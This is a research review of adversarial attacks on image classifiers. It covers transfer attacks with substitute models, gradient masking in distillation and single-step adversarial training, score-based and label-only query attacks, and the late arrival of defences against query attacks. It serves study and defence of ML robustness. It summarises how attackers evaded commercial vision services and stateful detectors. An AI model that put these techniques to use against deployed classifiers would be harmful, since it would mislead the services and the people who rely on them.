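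Substitute-model attacks worked on commercial services. Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's platforms and used 800 queries to each classifier to train a logistic-regression substitute. They then perturbed 10,000 MNIST test images by running FGSM on the substitutes. Amazon's model misclassified 96.2% of the perturbed images and Google's 88.9%. MNIST is an easy dataset, and the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 was nearly ten times the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10. But the same 800 queries sufficed for all 10,000 images, whereas the query attacks in the first section need new queries for each image.

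Papernot and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST networks trained at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM performed poorly when computed directly on a distilled network, but succeeded at every temperature when computed on a substitute. They suggest that distillation shrinks the gradients around the training images, while the undistilled substitute keeps the gradients that FGSM needs.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concluded that transfer attacks can evade any defence that interferes with the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's wrong predictions. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposed a repaired version of distillation, accepted that the original had destroyed gradients instead of reducing the model's error. White-box attackers did not need a substitute model to defeat distillation. According to the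 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which search for a perturbation by numerical optimisation, reportedly succeed against it. Distillation therefore made networks robust to two particular attacks, but not to white-box attackers in general.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained MNIST networks. On a network trained on FGSM perturbations of size 0.15, substitute attacks succeeded far more often than direct attacks, even though they used less information about the network. The rates were 38.5% and 10.1% for attacks of size 0.3, and 71.3% and 43.3% for size 0.4. On a network trained on perturbations of size 0.3, both attacks succeeded about 1% of the time at size 0.3, and the direct attack succeeded more often at size 0.4, at 29.6% compared with 10.3%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training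 against very small perturbations merely masks gradients, while training against larger ones gives real protection. The first half of this conclusion has held up better than the second. Every attack in the comparison took a single step, so the 1% success rate is weak evidence of how well the network would resist a stronger attack.

### Training against single-step attacks

Single-step training also masked gradients on ImageNet, where the training perturbations were the same size as the attack's. It was attractive because it needs much less computation than multi-step training. A team led by Alexey Kurakin had earlier used it to train an Inception v3 network. The network resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Because multi-step examples transferred poorly between models, the team concluded that the network should also be safe from black-box attackers.

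Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this was wrong. The training procedure rewards a low loss on the examples that the single-step attack produces, and a network can achieve that in two ways. It can become robust. Or it can become a network on which the single-step attack works badly, so that

$$L(h(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}), y) \ll \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(h(x'), y),$$

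where $h$ is the trained network and $L$ its loss. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. They compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designer intended.

This can happen even when the gradient is not small. Adding the ripple $0.05 \sin(100(0.6 - a))$ to the toy margin never changes the margin by more than 0.05, but it changes the slope in $a$ at the original image from 2 to −3. The single-step attacker now raises $a$ to 0.8 instead of lowering it and ends with a margin of about 0.65. The old adversarial example still works, with a margin of about −0.05. A query attacker with a probe length of 0.01 makes the same mistake as the white-box attacker, but a probe of 0.1 is longer than the ripple's period and gives the right sign for the slope.

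Measurements on the Inception networks are consistent with this explanation. Tramèr and colleagues compared the single-step attack with an iterative one on 1,000 images. The single-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat around the images.

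They then computed single-step examples on several networks and tested each set on the others, using 10,000 test images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/256. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassified 69.6% of the examples computed on itself and 43.8% of those computed on an Inception v4, which is the usual pattern, since an attacker with the target's parameters normally does best. Adversarial training reversed this order. The adversarially trained v3 misclassified 26.6% of its own examples and 36.3% of those from Inception v4, and an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 showed the same reversal, with 21.4% and 31.0%. Examples computed on the adversarially trained networks were also weaker against ordinary ones. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples from the ordinary v3 but 31.1% of those from the trained version. Adversarial training had apparently done more than make the networks memorise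 how to classify one kind of perturbed image; it had also made the attack produce weaker examples when computed on them.

A white-box attacker could also get around the masking. Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before computing the gradient, which moves the image out of the strongly curved region. This single-step attack clearly outperformed plain FGSM at the same budget.

Their fix, *ensemble adversarial training*, adds adversarial examples computed on other networks that are fixed in advance. The network being trained can't weaken those examples, so the degenerate shortcut no longer works. One of the resulting models won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which the attackers were other entrants without access to its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues also bound the error under future black-box attacks, provided that these are not much stronger on average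 than the ones used in training. They tested the ImageNet models only against attackers who don't interact with the target. A query attacker adjusts each example using the target's outputs, and the training gives no reason to expect such attacks to meet the bound's condition, so a good result against transfer attacks is weak evidence about query attacks.

Later work tried to fix single-step training itself. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes models trained with the standard method as pseudo-robust and adds penalty terms to the training loss to prevent masking. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) identifies overfitting to single-step examples as the problem and counters it by applying dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, on a schedule. Tramèr and colleagues had found that dropout on the input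 sometimes helped on MNIST but that dropout in later layers did not. Both 2020 papers report robustness to single-step and multi-step attacks, but masking can make white-box tests of either kind unreliable.

### Query attacks as a diagnostic

By 2018, researchers had begun to check published white-box results with gradient-free attacks. Uesato and colleagues broke PixelDefend this way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner treat black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones as a sign that the defence obscures its gradients.

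As the example of the 1,000 images showed, if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, the white-box test was weak. Kurakin's Inception network had 36.3% error under transfer but only 26.6% under direct attack, and the MNIST network trained on perturbations of 0.15 also did worse under transfer. The cause could be gradient masking or a badly tuned gradient attack, with too few steps or a poor step size, but the published robust accuracy is too high either way.

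The choice of black-box attack for checking a defence depends on the suspected cause of gradient masking. Square Attack suits rounding and rippled losses because it makes large changes. A decision-based attack may be needed when the output is saturated, since the scores can be as uninformative as the gradient. A transfer attack is more likely than a query attack to reveal gradient masking caused by randomness.

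Comparing the two attacks can't show that a defence is robust, though, because both may fail even if the defence hasn't removed any adversarial examples. A randomised defence with saturated scores could cause this.

### Nine defences under substitute attacks

Mahmood and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, on nine defences from 2018 or later, most of them published at leading conferences. Most of the original papers had tested white-box attacks and at most a weak black-box one. Mahmood and colleagues tested all nine defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using the same underlying network design where they could.

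They tested two black-box attackers. The "pure" attacker, described in the previous section, never queried the defence. The "adaptive" attacker replaced the original labels of its training images with the defence's own, then enlarged the set with Papernot and colleagues' method. They tested the adaptive attacker with 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data. Each attacker computed adversarial examples on the substitute with six white-box methods, both targeted and untargeted. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

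For each defence they report

$$A_i = D_i - V,$$

where $D_i$ is the share of adversarial examples that fail against defence $i$, and $V$ is the share that fail against the undefended network under the same kind of attack. A result of "25%" is thus a difference of 25 percentage points. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than that against the adaptive attacker with all the training data, whichever of the twelve attacks they faced.

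The table gives results for untargeted MIM, an iterative gradient method with momentum and the most effective attack on the undefended networks. Those networks withstood 25.9% of the examples on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on Fashion-MNIST. Each entry is the change from the undefended network, in percentage points.

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-10, under attack | CIFAR-10, clean | Fashion-MNIST, under attack | Fashion-MNIST, clean |
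|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz-8 | Networks with secret image transformations must agree, or the system refuses | +66.7 | −17.1 | +80.9 | −15.8 |
| Odds | Tests whether scores shift suspiciously under added noise | +31.9 | −21.4 | +2.4 | −18.1 |
| BaRT-4 | Random sequence of four image transformations | +18.4 | −17.7 | +27.3 | −10.6 |
| Feature Distillation | JPEG-style compression tuned to networks | +13.8 | −21.5 | −4.3 | −8.2 |
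| ComDefend | Compresses and reconstructs the image, with noise | +8.4 | −4.3 | +7.4 | −0.5 |
| Distribution classifier | Classifies the spread of outputs over randomly resized copies | −1.0 | −9.6 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| ECOC | Networks output a code word for each class | −3.0 | −3.7 | +7.4 | −1.4 |
| ADP | Ensemble trained to disagree about the wrong classes | −11.2 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| k-WTA | Each layer passes on only its largest values | −12.4 | −5.3 | −4.8 | −0.5 |

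BUZz passed the 25-point mark on both datasets, Odds only on CIFAR-10 and BaRT only on Fashion-MNIST. All three lost considerable clean accuracy. The k-WTA network, which openly masks gradients by using activations that jump as the input changes, was more vulnerable than an undefended network. Mahmood and colleagues attribute its poor result on CIFAR-10 to a slightly lower clean accuracy caused by different software. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because an attacker with 25% of the training data left k-WTA 26 points below the undefended network, while their clean accuracy differed by 5 points.

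On CIFAR-10, no defence could have gained the 25 points the threshold requires against eight of the twelve attacks, because the undefended network already withstood at least 77.7% of their examples. A gain that large was possible only against the untargeted versions of four methods, where the undefended network withstood between 26% and 39% of the examples, but most defences still added little.

The measure also overstates the robustness of defences with low clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Feature Distillation withstood one weak attack 96.6% of the time although it classified only 71% of clean images correctly, so the adaptive tests must have started from images that each defence got right. $D_i$ is therefore an attack failure rate, as the first section uses the term. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives a rough robust accuracy for untargeted MIM. On CIFAR-10 this is 24% for the undefended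 network, 41% for Odds and 70% for BUZz-8. On Fashion-MNIST, BaRT-4 raises it from about 10% to 32%. Only BUZz gains more than 25 points by this estimate. Even these figures overstate the robustness of Odds and BUZz, since Mahmood and colleagues count a refusal as a failed attack.

BUZz's success should also be treated with caution, because Mahmood and two of his co-authors had helped design it for exactly this kind of attacker, and their results suggest that the attack on BUZz-8 was not as strong as it could have been. On Fashion-MNIST, 8.0% of the adaptive attacker's untargeted MIM examples succeeded, against 9.7% for the pure attacker, who knew less. When BUZz refuses an image, the adaptive attacker discards it and so has less data for the substitute. Mahmood and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could use the refused images.

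### What the attackers used queries for

Both attackers depended on substitute models. The pure attacker made no queries before submitting the finished examples. The adaptive attacker made many, but only to label training data, not to adjust individual adversarial examples. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and four rounds of training, the set grows to 400,000 images, and the defence has to label each one. Once the substitute is ready, the attacker can make further examples without more queries. Noisy answers to small probes matter little because the attacker never compares neighbouring points.

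The labels helped the attacker. On Fashion-MNIST, the adaptive attacker's success rate was at least 20 points higher than the pure attacker's against seven of the nine defences, all except BaRT and BUZz. Even the undefended network withstood only 11.1% of the adaptive attacker's untargeted MIM examples, compared with 35.1% of the pure attacker's. Part of the gain may come from the extra synthetic images rather than the labels, because the pure attacker trained only on the original set. More training data also helped. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network withstood 79.3% of the untargeted MIM examples when the attacker held 1% of the data, but 25.9% when the attacker held all of it. For an owner with a private training set, the figure would be closer to 79.3%.

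Mahmood and colleagues left out score-based and decision-based attacks because, they argue, gradient masking can stop the score-based ones and a little randomness is enough to hamper both. This is a fair reason to prefer transfer attacks for BaRT or ComDefend, which randomise, but it is less convincing for ADP, ECOC or k-WTA, which do not. Query attacks on those three would have been informative. The study shows that white-box tests had overstated the protection against transfer attacks, but it does not measure how the nine defences fare against query attacks.

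### Whether the defences were simply bad

A defender of the worst-case argument can reply that distillation, single-step training and k-WTA were never robust to white-box attacks, so their failure against black-box attacks can't show that white-box robustness fails to carry over.

The reply is correct. Four of the nine had already given way to better white-box attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), as Mahmood and colleagues recount. More iterations were enough to weaken ADP. A custom loss function exposed Odds and ECOC, and 400 iterations with averaged gradients did the same for k-WTA. For the others, the substitute attacks themselves set an upper limit on white-box robustness. The failures refute the published measurements and leave the inequality $A_W \le A_Q$ untouched, and a defence with sound white-box robustness at the same budget would have survived.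 (A loss at the budget of 0.05 that Mahmood and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10 does not contradict a claim made for 8/255.)

The reply can't help an owner who has to choose a defence from published results. Reviewers at leading conferences had accepted most of the nine defences because their white-box results looked like those of a sound defence. In several cases, a black-box test would have revealed signs of a problem with modest effort, which is a good practical reason to run one even if the owner completely accepts the worst-case argument.

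The "seven out of nine" result does not cover adversarial training, so it is not a failure rate for white-box defences in general. Mahmood and colleagues excluded adversarial training because an owner can combine it with almost any of the nine defences, and because it would obscure what each contributes by itself. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues had already judged it the most promising route to robust models. They objected to the single-step version, and training on strong multi-step attacks leaves much less room for the degenerate shortcut.

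## How adversarially trained models fare against query attacks

The worst-case argument is most likely to hold for models adversarially trained on strong multi-step attacks. This training removes adversarial examples instead of hiding the gradient, so query attackers should also find fewer of them, and tests on images confirm that they do. The number they still find depends heavily on the attack, and a weak attack can make a model look several times as robust as it is.

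### Seven score-based attacks

Qin and colleagues ran seven score-based attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two networks, a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They attacked the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 10,000 queries per image. Six of the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

Three of the attacks estimate the gradient. NES is the paired-query method of Ilyas and colleagues, ZO-signSGD is closely related to it, and Bandit adds prior knowledge about what gradients look like. The others are search methods. SignHunter and ECO, like Square Attack, look for the best pattern of upward and downward changes. SimBA tries one direction at a time from a set of mutually perpendicular directions, under an ℓ2 budget.

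The table gives attack failure rates in per cent. For the adversarially trained models, robust accuracy is estimated as in the first section, by multiplying the failure rate by clean accuracy.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Robust accuracy | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 6 | 86.2 | 77 | 23.5 | 81.5 | 50 |
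| NES | 1 | 80.7 | 72 | 0 | 72.4 | 45 |
| SimBA (ℓ2) | 4 | 63.5 | 57 | 28.1 | 65.1 | 40 |
| Bandit | 3 | 62.3 | 56 | 2 | 41.6 | 26 |
| Square | 2 | 49.9 | 45 | 0 | 15.9 | 10 |
| ECO | 0 | 48.4 | 43 | 0 | 20.0 | 12 |
| SignHunter | 3 | 47.6 | 43 | 3 | 28.9 | 18 |

Adversarial training raised the failure rate of every attack on both datasets. But attackers can choose their method, so the relevant figure for each dataset is its lowest robust accuracy, about 43% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. These figures are upper bounds, because Square or ECO would succeed on some images where SignHunter fails.

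The NES figures are badly misleading on their own. On ImageNet, NES failed on 72.4% of images while Square failed on 15.9%, so at least 56.5% of the images had an adversarial example within the budget that NES missed. A tester who ran only NES would have estimated robust accuracy at 45% instead of 10%. NES may simply make poor use of its queries, so gradient masking isn't needed to explain the gap. A trial run on an undefended model would not have revealed the problem, because both attacks succeeded on every image against the ordinary ResNet-50.

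The poor ImageNet result does not contradict the worst-case argument. If the model was trained for the usual perturbation limit of 4/255, the attackers' budget of 0.05 was more than three times that limit, and premise 2 fails. On CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is 8/255, the ratio would be about 1.6. Qin and colleagues also took the two models from different sources. The CIFAR-10 model came from a 2020 study led by Sven Gowal and was chosen because it was more robust than other adversarially trained models, while the ImageNet model came from a public library. The gap between the datasets therefore doesn't show that adversarial training works worse on large photographs.

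Successful attacks also needed more queries. Square needed 137 on average against the ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 1,135 against the adversarially trained one, and on ImageNet its average rose from 77 to 1,109. These averages leave out failed attacks, so they can understate how many queries an attack needs. For ZO-signSGD on ImageNet, the average even fell, from 2,013 to 1,689, probably because the attack now succeeded only on the easier images.

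An attacker who can't tell in advance which images will hold out pays for the failures too. If every failed attempt uses all 10,000 queries, Square costs about 11,100 queries per success against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and 340 against the ordinary one. At the Clarifai price quoted earlier, that is about 27 dollars instead of 80 cents. On ImageNet the cost rises from 77 queries to about 3,000, or roughly 7 dollars. (Giving up sooner on stubborn images would make the attack cheaper.)

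### Attackers who see only labels

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tested adversarially trained networks against decision-based attackers. Their own attack, DPAttack, belongs to a family that changes every pixel value by the same amount $r$, either up or down. The attacker then only has to find a good pattern of signs $d$, and measures each pattern by how far the image must move before the label changes:

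$$g(d) = \min\{\, r > 0 : F(x + r\,d) \neq y \,\},$$

where $F(x)$ is the predicted label. The attacker flips the signs of a group of pixels, checks whether the boundary is now closer, and keeps the flip if it is. The attack succeeds once $g(d)$ is no larger than the perturbation budget.

In the toy example, with margin $2a + b - 1$ at $(0.6, 0.3)$, lowering $a$ and raising $b$ reaches the boundary at $r = 0.5$. If the attacker flips the sign for $b$, so that both pixels go down, the boundary is at about 0.17, within the budget of 0.2. The attacker has used only labels to find the step that the white-box attacker read off the gradient.

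Liu and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about the loss, that searches of this kind approach the sign of the true gradient. With enough queries, a label-only attacker therefore has roughly the information that FGSM, the single-step white-box attack, starts with. A network trained against multi-step PGD should withstand such an attack fairly well. DPAttack mainly reaches the same point with fewer queries. It derives its first pattern from the image's own frequencies, which requires no queries, and then flips connected runs of equal signs together instead of dividing the image into fixed blocks.

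With 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the better of two DPAttack variants succeeded on 22.5% of images against an adversarially trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and 50.5% against one on ImageNet. It succeeded on 98% against an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 95.5% against an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The architectures differ, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains most of it, since DPAttack also succeeded on 89.5% of images against an ordinary vision transformer and 98.5% against a DenseNet.

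Each test used only 200 images, and DPAttack succeeded on 11 more than ADBA, the strongest earlier attack on the ImageNet model. The difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks is far too large to be chance. The success rates must exclude images the models already misclassified, because the weakest attack succeeded on 3.5% of images against the adversarially trained ImageNet model, and no such model has an error rate that low on unaltered images.

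The ImageNet model was trained for a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, so an attack at 0.05 again exceeds that budget. DPAttack succeeded on 28% of images at 0.03, 73.5% at 0.08 and 87% at 0.10. Protection therefore weakened gradually outside the training budget, unlike in the MNIST example of the first section, where accuracy fell sharply.

At 0.05, half of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained ImageNet model needed 73 queries or fewer, compared with 44 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The cap of 1,000 queries keeps both figures down. Adversarial training left far fewer images vulnerable, but it did not make those images hard to attack. Many attacks on them would still succeed if the model's owner limited customers to a hundred queries per image.

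Ordinary networks can also look robust when the attacker has made few queries. Zheng and colleagues found that networks with smoother decision boundaries, such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers, resist query attacks better than older designs, and that images far from the boundary take more queries to attack. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a different architecture mostly delays a successful attack. Within 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 30% of images against their ordinary vision transformer, compared with 51.5% against the ResNet-50, but with 10,000 queries it succeeded on all of them.

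The results for the adversarially trained networks also call for caution, because Liu and colleagues stopped those attacks at 1,000 queries. Against a large CLIP model without adversarial training, success rose from 77% at 1,000 queries to 98.5% at 15,000. The 28% success rate measured at 0.03 may therefore be well below what an attacker could achieve with more queries. The rate will level off if the network is truly robust on many images, but only a much longer attack or a strong white-box test would show where.

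Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks that use substitute models, such as BASES, make more efficient use of queries and perturbation budgets than other score-based attacks, but this advantage may not hold against adversarially trained models. BASES had a success rate of only 2.8% against a robust ResNet-50, as mentioned earlier, though perhaps only because its substitutes were a poor guide to the target. Adversarially trained substitutes might do considerably better, since Zheng and colleagues think attacks transfer between similarly trained models because those models attend to similar frequencies in the image.

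Owners of commercial services appear not to have adopted adversarial training widely. At a budget of 0.05, one variant of DPAttack succeeded on between 75% and 100% of images against four image-labelling services, including Google's and Baidu's, with about 20 queries per success. The services use their own lists of labels, so the rates aren't strictly comparable with those for ImageNet networks, but they look much more like the results for ordinary models. (A version of the attack with added noise also got past Blacklight, a stateful defence.)

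### Trained for one norm, attacked in another

SimBA is the only attack in Qin and colleagues' table that uses a different norm from the one used in adversarial training. The models were trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, while SimBA had an ℓ2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet.

Whether ℓ∞ training covers such a perturbation depends on how the attacker distributes it. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each by about 0.018, or 4.6/255, which is well inside an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If the attacker concentrates the same length on fewer than about 1,000 values, some must change by more than 8/255, and the ℓ∞ result no longer applies. On ImageNet, with roughly 150,000 values per image, a change of length 5 fits inside a budget of 4/255 when spread evenly, but not when concentrated on fewer than about 100,000 values.

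Adversarial training did give some protection against SimBA, whose failure rate rose from 4% to 63.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.1% to 65.1% on ImageNet. But SimBA had a harder task than the other attacks, so these results don't show that ℓ∞ training is enough. Changing every value by 0.05 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 19 on ImageNet, several times SimBA's budgets. Liu and colleagues found the same difference on an ordinary ResNet-50, where DPAttack with 5,000 queries succeeded on every image under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 but on at most 67.5% under an ℓ2 budget of 5.

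A stronger ℓ2 attack, particularly one that makes large changes in a small part of the image, could give quite different results on the adversarially trained models. An owner who expects such attacks needs to test the models against them or include them in training.

### White-box and query attacks on one video model

The most direct way to check the worst-case argument is to run white-box and query attacks on the same adversarially trained model. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) does this for video anomaly detection, in which a model scores each frame for how abnormal it looks. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and a successful attack can push AUROC towards zero by making normal frames score higher than abnormal ones. Both training and testing used an ℓ∞ budget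 of only 0.5/255.

| Attack | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 80.2 | 78.9 |
| NES | 84.2 | 79.8 | 78.4 |
| Bandit | 83.5 | 79.3 | 77.9 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 77.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| AutoAttack | 73.1 | 72.1 | 74.7 |

On all three datasets, the query attacks did less damage than PGD, and PGD did less than AutoAttack, as the argument predicts. Nafez and colleagues conclude that robustness from adversarial training transfers to black-box attacks, which their results support, but not strongly. The two query attacks, NES and Bandit, work by estimating gradients. Attacks of this kind did worse than search attacks on images, and here they have about 2.4 million values to estimate for each group of 16 frames. Nafez and colleagues give no query budget with these results, and they don't report the query attacks on a normally trained version of the model, which fell below 10%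 under PGD on all three datasets. Without that comparison, the adversarially trained model's losses of about one point or less under the query attacks on UCF-Crime and MSAD could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak.

*FrameShield* also shows how much a model's robustness depends on the attack used in training. The training videos have only one label each, so the usual method scores each video by its highest-scoring frame. The gradient then passes through only that frame, and the attack leaves the others unchanged. Nafez and colleagues adversarially trained a model this way, and its AUROC under PGD on TAD was 26.1%. When they generated a label for every frame and attacked all the frames during training, the AUROC was 77.2%. Only the second model had been trained against an attack like the one in the test. Single-step training on ImageNet had also suffered from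 a weak training attack.

### Whether the protection is worth its cost

Qin and colleagues argue that adversarial training is "not a very suitable choice for black-box defense". They want a defence that keeps clean accuracy, needs little computation and works on a model that has already been trained. They also object that adversarial training often generalises poorly to new inputs and attacks.

As a judgement about protection, this doesn't fit their own results. Six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and four of the seven on ImageNet failed more often against adversarial training than against their random noise, and they got their best results by adding noise to the adversarially trained models. Adversarial training also helps against white-box and transfer attacks, which a defence aimed at queries may not slow down at all.

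Their complaint about lost accuracy is better founded. The adversarially trained models had a clean accuracy of 89.48% instead of 96.60% on CIFAR-10, and 61.60% instead of 74.90% on ImageNet. Nafez and colleagues mention a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 that lost 10 points, from 75.8% to 65.8%, while their own video model lost between 1.5 and 8.3 points of AUROC, depending on the dataset. When they trained on one video dataset with larger perturbation budgets, 1/255 and 2/255, the model did little better than guessing even on clean videos.

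The training objective also affects how much clean performance a model loses. Nafez and colleagues tried TRADES, a loss with separate terms for correct answers on clean inputs and stable answers under attack. On TAD, it raised clean AUROC from 85.1% to 90.1% but lowered AUROC under PGD from 77.2% to 61.5%. A model's owner can therefore choose how much clean performance to give up, but in these tests giving up less also meant less robustness.

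Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attackers submit finished adversarial examples. Suppose a share $q$ of the images that matter to the owner are attacked and the rest are ordinary. Adversarial training breaks even when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{C_0 - C_1}{R_1 - R_0},$$

where $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the clean accuracies of the ordinary and adversarially trained models, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ their robust accuracies. Against the strongest single attack on each model in Qin and colleagues' table, $R_0$ is zero on both datasets, and $R_1$ is about 43% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. The break-even share is then about one image in seven on CIFAR-10 and more than half on ImageNet.

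Few services are likely to face attacks that often, so Qin and colleagues have a point if all mistakes are equally bad. But if a mistake caused by an attacker does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even shares fall to about one in 600 and one in 75. The ImageNet figure would also be lower if the attackers had kept to the budget the model was trained for.

Adversarial training requires extra computation from the developer, but the finished model answers queries at the usual speed. Qin and colleagues used adversarially trained models that others had published, but such models don't help a company that has its own classes or data.

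## Why defences against query attacks came late

Qin and colleagues argued that adversarial training suits black-box defence poorly, and they offered an alternative that needed less computation. For a long time, hardly anyone else had offered one. In *AdvMind*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) called research on defending against query attacks "still limited" and mentioned only one such defence, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) had proposed in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. (This is a different Chen from the first author of *ZOO*.) In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) put the same defence in a footnote because it was still an unpublished preprint. In 2021, Qin and colleagues still found the subject little studied.

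By October 2026, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) referred to "a large body of work" on defences against query attacks. "Large" slightly overstates it, since the paper cites eight papers, but six of them date from 2021 or later. Research on detecting attacks from past queries had also matured enough for *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) to derive theoretical limits on how well such detection can perform.

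### From ZOO to altered scores

The table lists the main attacks and defences in order. The last entry is AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers). According to Fu and colleagues, it is the first defence to alter a model's scores after the prediction without needing access to the model.

| Date | Name | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ZOO | Score-based attack that estimates the gradient coordinate by coordinate |
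| 2017 | Boundary Attack | Decision-based attack that follows the boundary |
| 2018 | NES | Attack that estimates the gradient from random directions |
| July 2019 | Stateful detection | Defence that looks for similar queries in a user's history |
| 2019 | Square Attack | Score-based random search |
| June 2020 | Blacklight | Defence that compares fingerprints of queries |
| June 2020 | AdvMind | Defence that infers which class the attacker wants |
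| 2021 | Random Noise Defense | Defence that adds a little noise to every query |
| 2022 | AAA | Defence that alters the returned scores |

How late the defences were depends on the starting point. Researchers had known about adversarial examples for six years when stateful detection appeared, but ZOO was only about two years old and NES little more than one. That isn't a long wait for a new kind of attack. The years after 2019 are harder to explain, because attacks kept needing fewer queries while only one or two new defences appeared each year.

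The table also omits defences that hamper query attackers but weren't designed to. Qin and colleagues list several earlier methods that randomise the input or add noise inside the network, and object that these reduce clean accuracy too much and take too long to train. Since randomness often makes gradient-free attacks fail, some owners probably had some protection before stateful detection existed, even though defences designed specifically for query attacks came late.

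### Attacks that had only just become practical

The simplest explanation is that there was little to defend against before 2017. Fu and colleagues credit ZOO, published that year, with outperforming attacks that relied on substitute models and with starting the wave of research on query attacks. But estimating one full gradient with ZOO's method took far more queries than a whole targeted attack with NES did a year later.

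The first defences also depended on having attacks to study. Chen and colleagues built their detector around the long runs of nearly identical images that NES and the Boundary Attack both send, despite their different methods. A defender could perhaps have predicted this pattern in 2016, but it was much easier to notice with two working attacks to record.

This explains the years up to 2018 well but the later years poorly. According to Li and colleagues, black-box research then went "almost entirely" into reducing the number of queries that attacks need. This may be partly because progress on attacks was easy to measure, since anyone could run a new attack on the same network and report a lower query count. A defence has to be tested against attackers who adapt to it, and in 2018 researchers had no agreed way to do that for query attacks.

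Pang et al., Li et al. and Chen et al. all describe the order of events, but none of them says the defences came late because the attacks were new. That explanation is an inference, though a safe one for the early years.

### Transfer attacks came first

Chen and colleagues explain why black-box defenders had focused on attacks other than query attacks. They divide black-box attacks into those that query the target and those that don't, and say that "significant prior work" had gone into defending against the second group while "limited work" addressed the first. The earliest black-box attacks on deep networks relied on transfer, and ensemble adversarial training was developed to defend against them. Pang and colleagues give the same account, and Li and colleagues regard substitute-model attacks as a problem with effective defences.

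Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way and attacked it with FGSM examples computed on another network. The attack succeeded 14.4% of the time, compared with 73.8% against an ordinary network. The training also raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%. Someone who thought of black-box attacks mainly as transfer attacks could reasonably have considered the problem under control.

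But the same network did little to stop the Boundary Attack. With up to 200,000 queries per image, the attack's best version succeeded on 95% of 100 images, compared with all 100 against the ordinary network. (The detector counted suspicious queries in these tests but did not block them.) NES succeeded on only 17%, so training against transfer can hinder some query attacks. It did not replace a defence aimed at query attacks, and Chen and colleagues list this as its main limitation.

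The early focus on transfer attacks therefore explains what black-box defenders worked on in 2016 and 2017. It doesn't explain why so few of them turned to query attacks after the Boundary Attack and NES were published, when the gap in existing defences was already obvious.

### Defences that a white-box test could not reward

The worst-case argument gave researchers a reason not to build a separate defence against query attacks, since a model robust to white-box attackers would resist query attackers too. The argument also set a test that most query defences were bound to fail, which was probably at least as important.

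Chen and colleagues come close to saying this. They write that earlier work had implicitly assumed that a defence must be a stateless function, which judges each input by itself. They add that a defence based on past queries is not feasible against white-box attackers, who work offline. Such a defence therefore does not improve the result of a white-box test, however well it catches query attackers. Researchers who expected reviewers to ask for white-box robust accuracy had little reason to build one.

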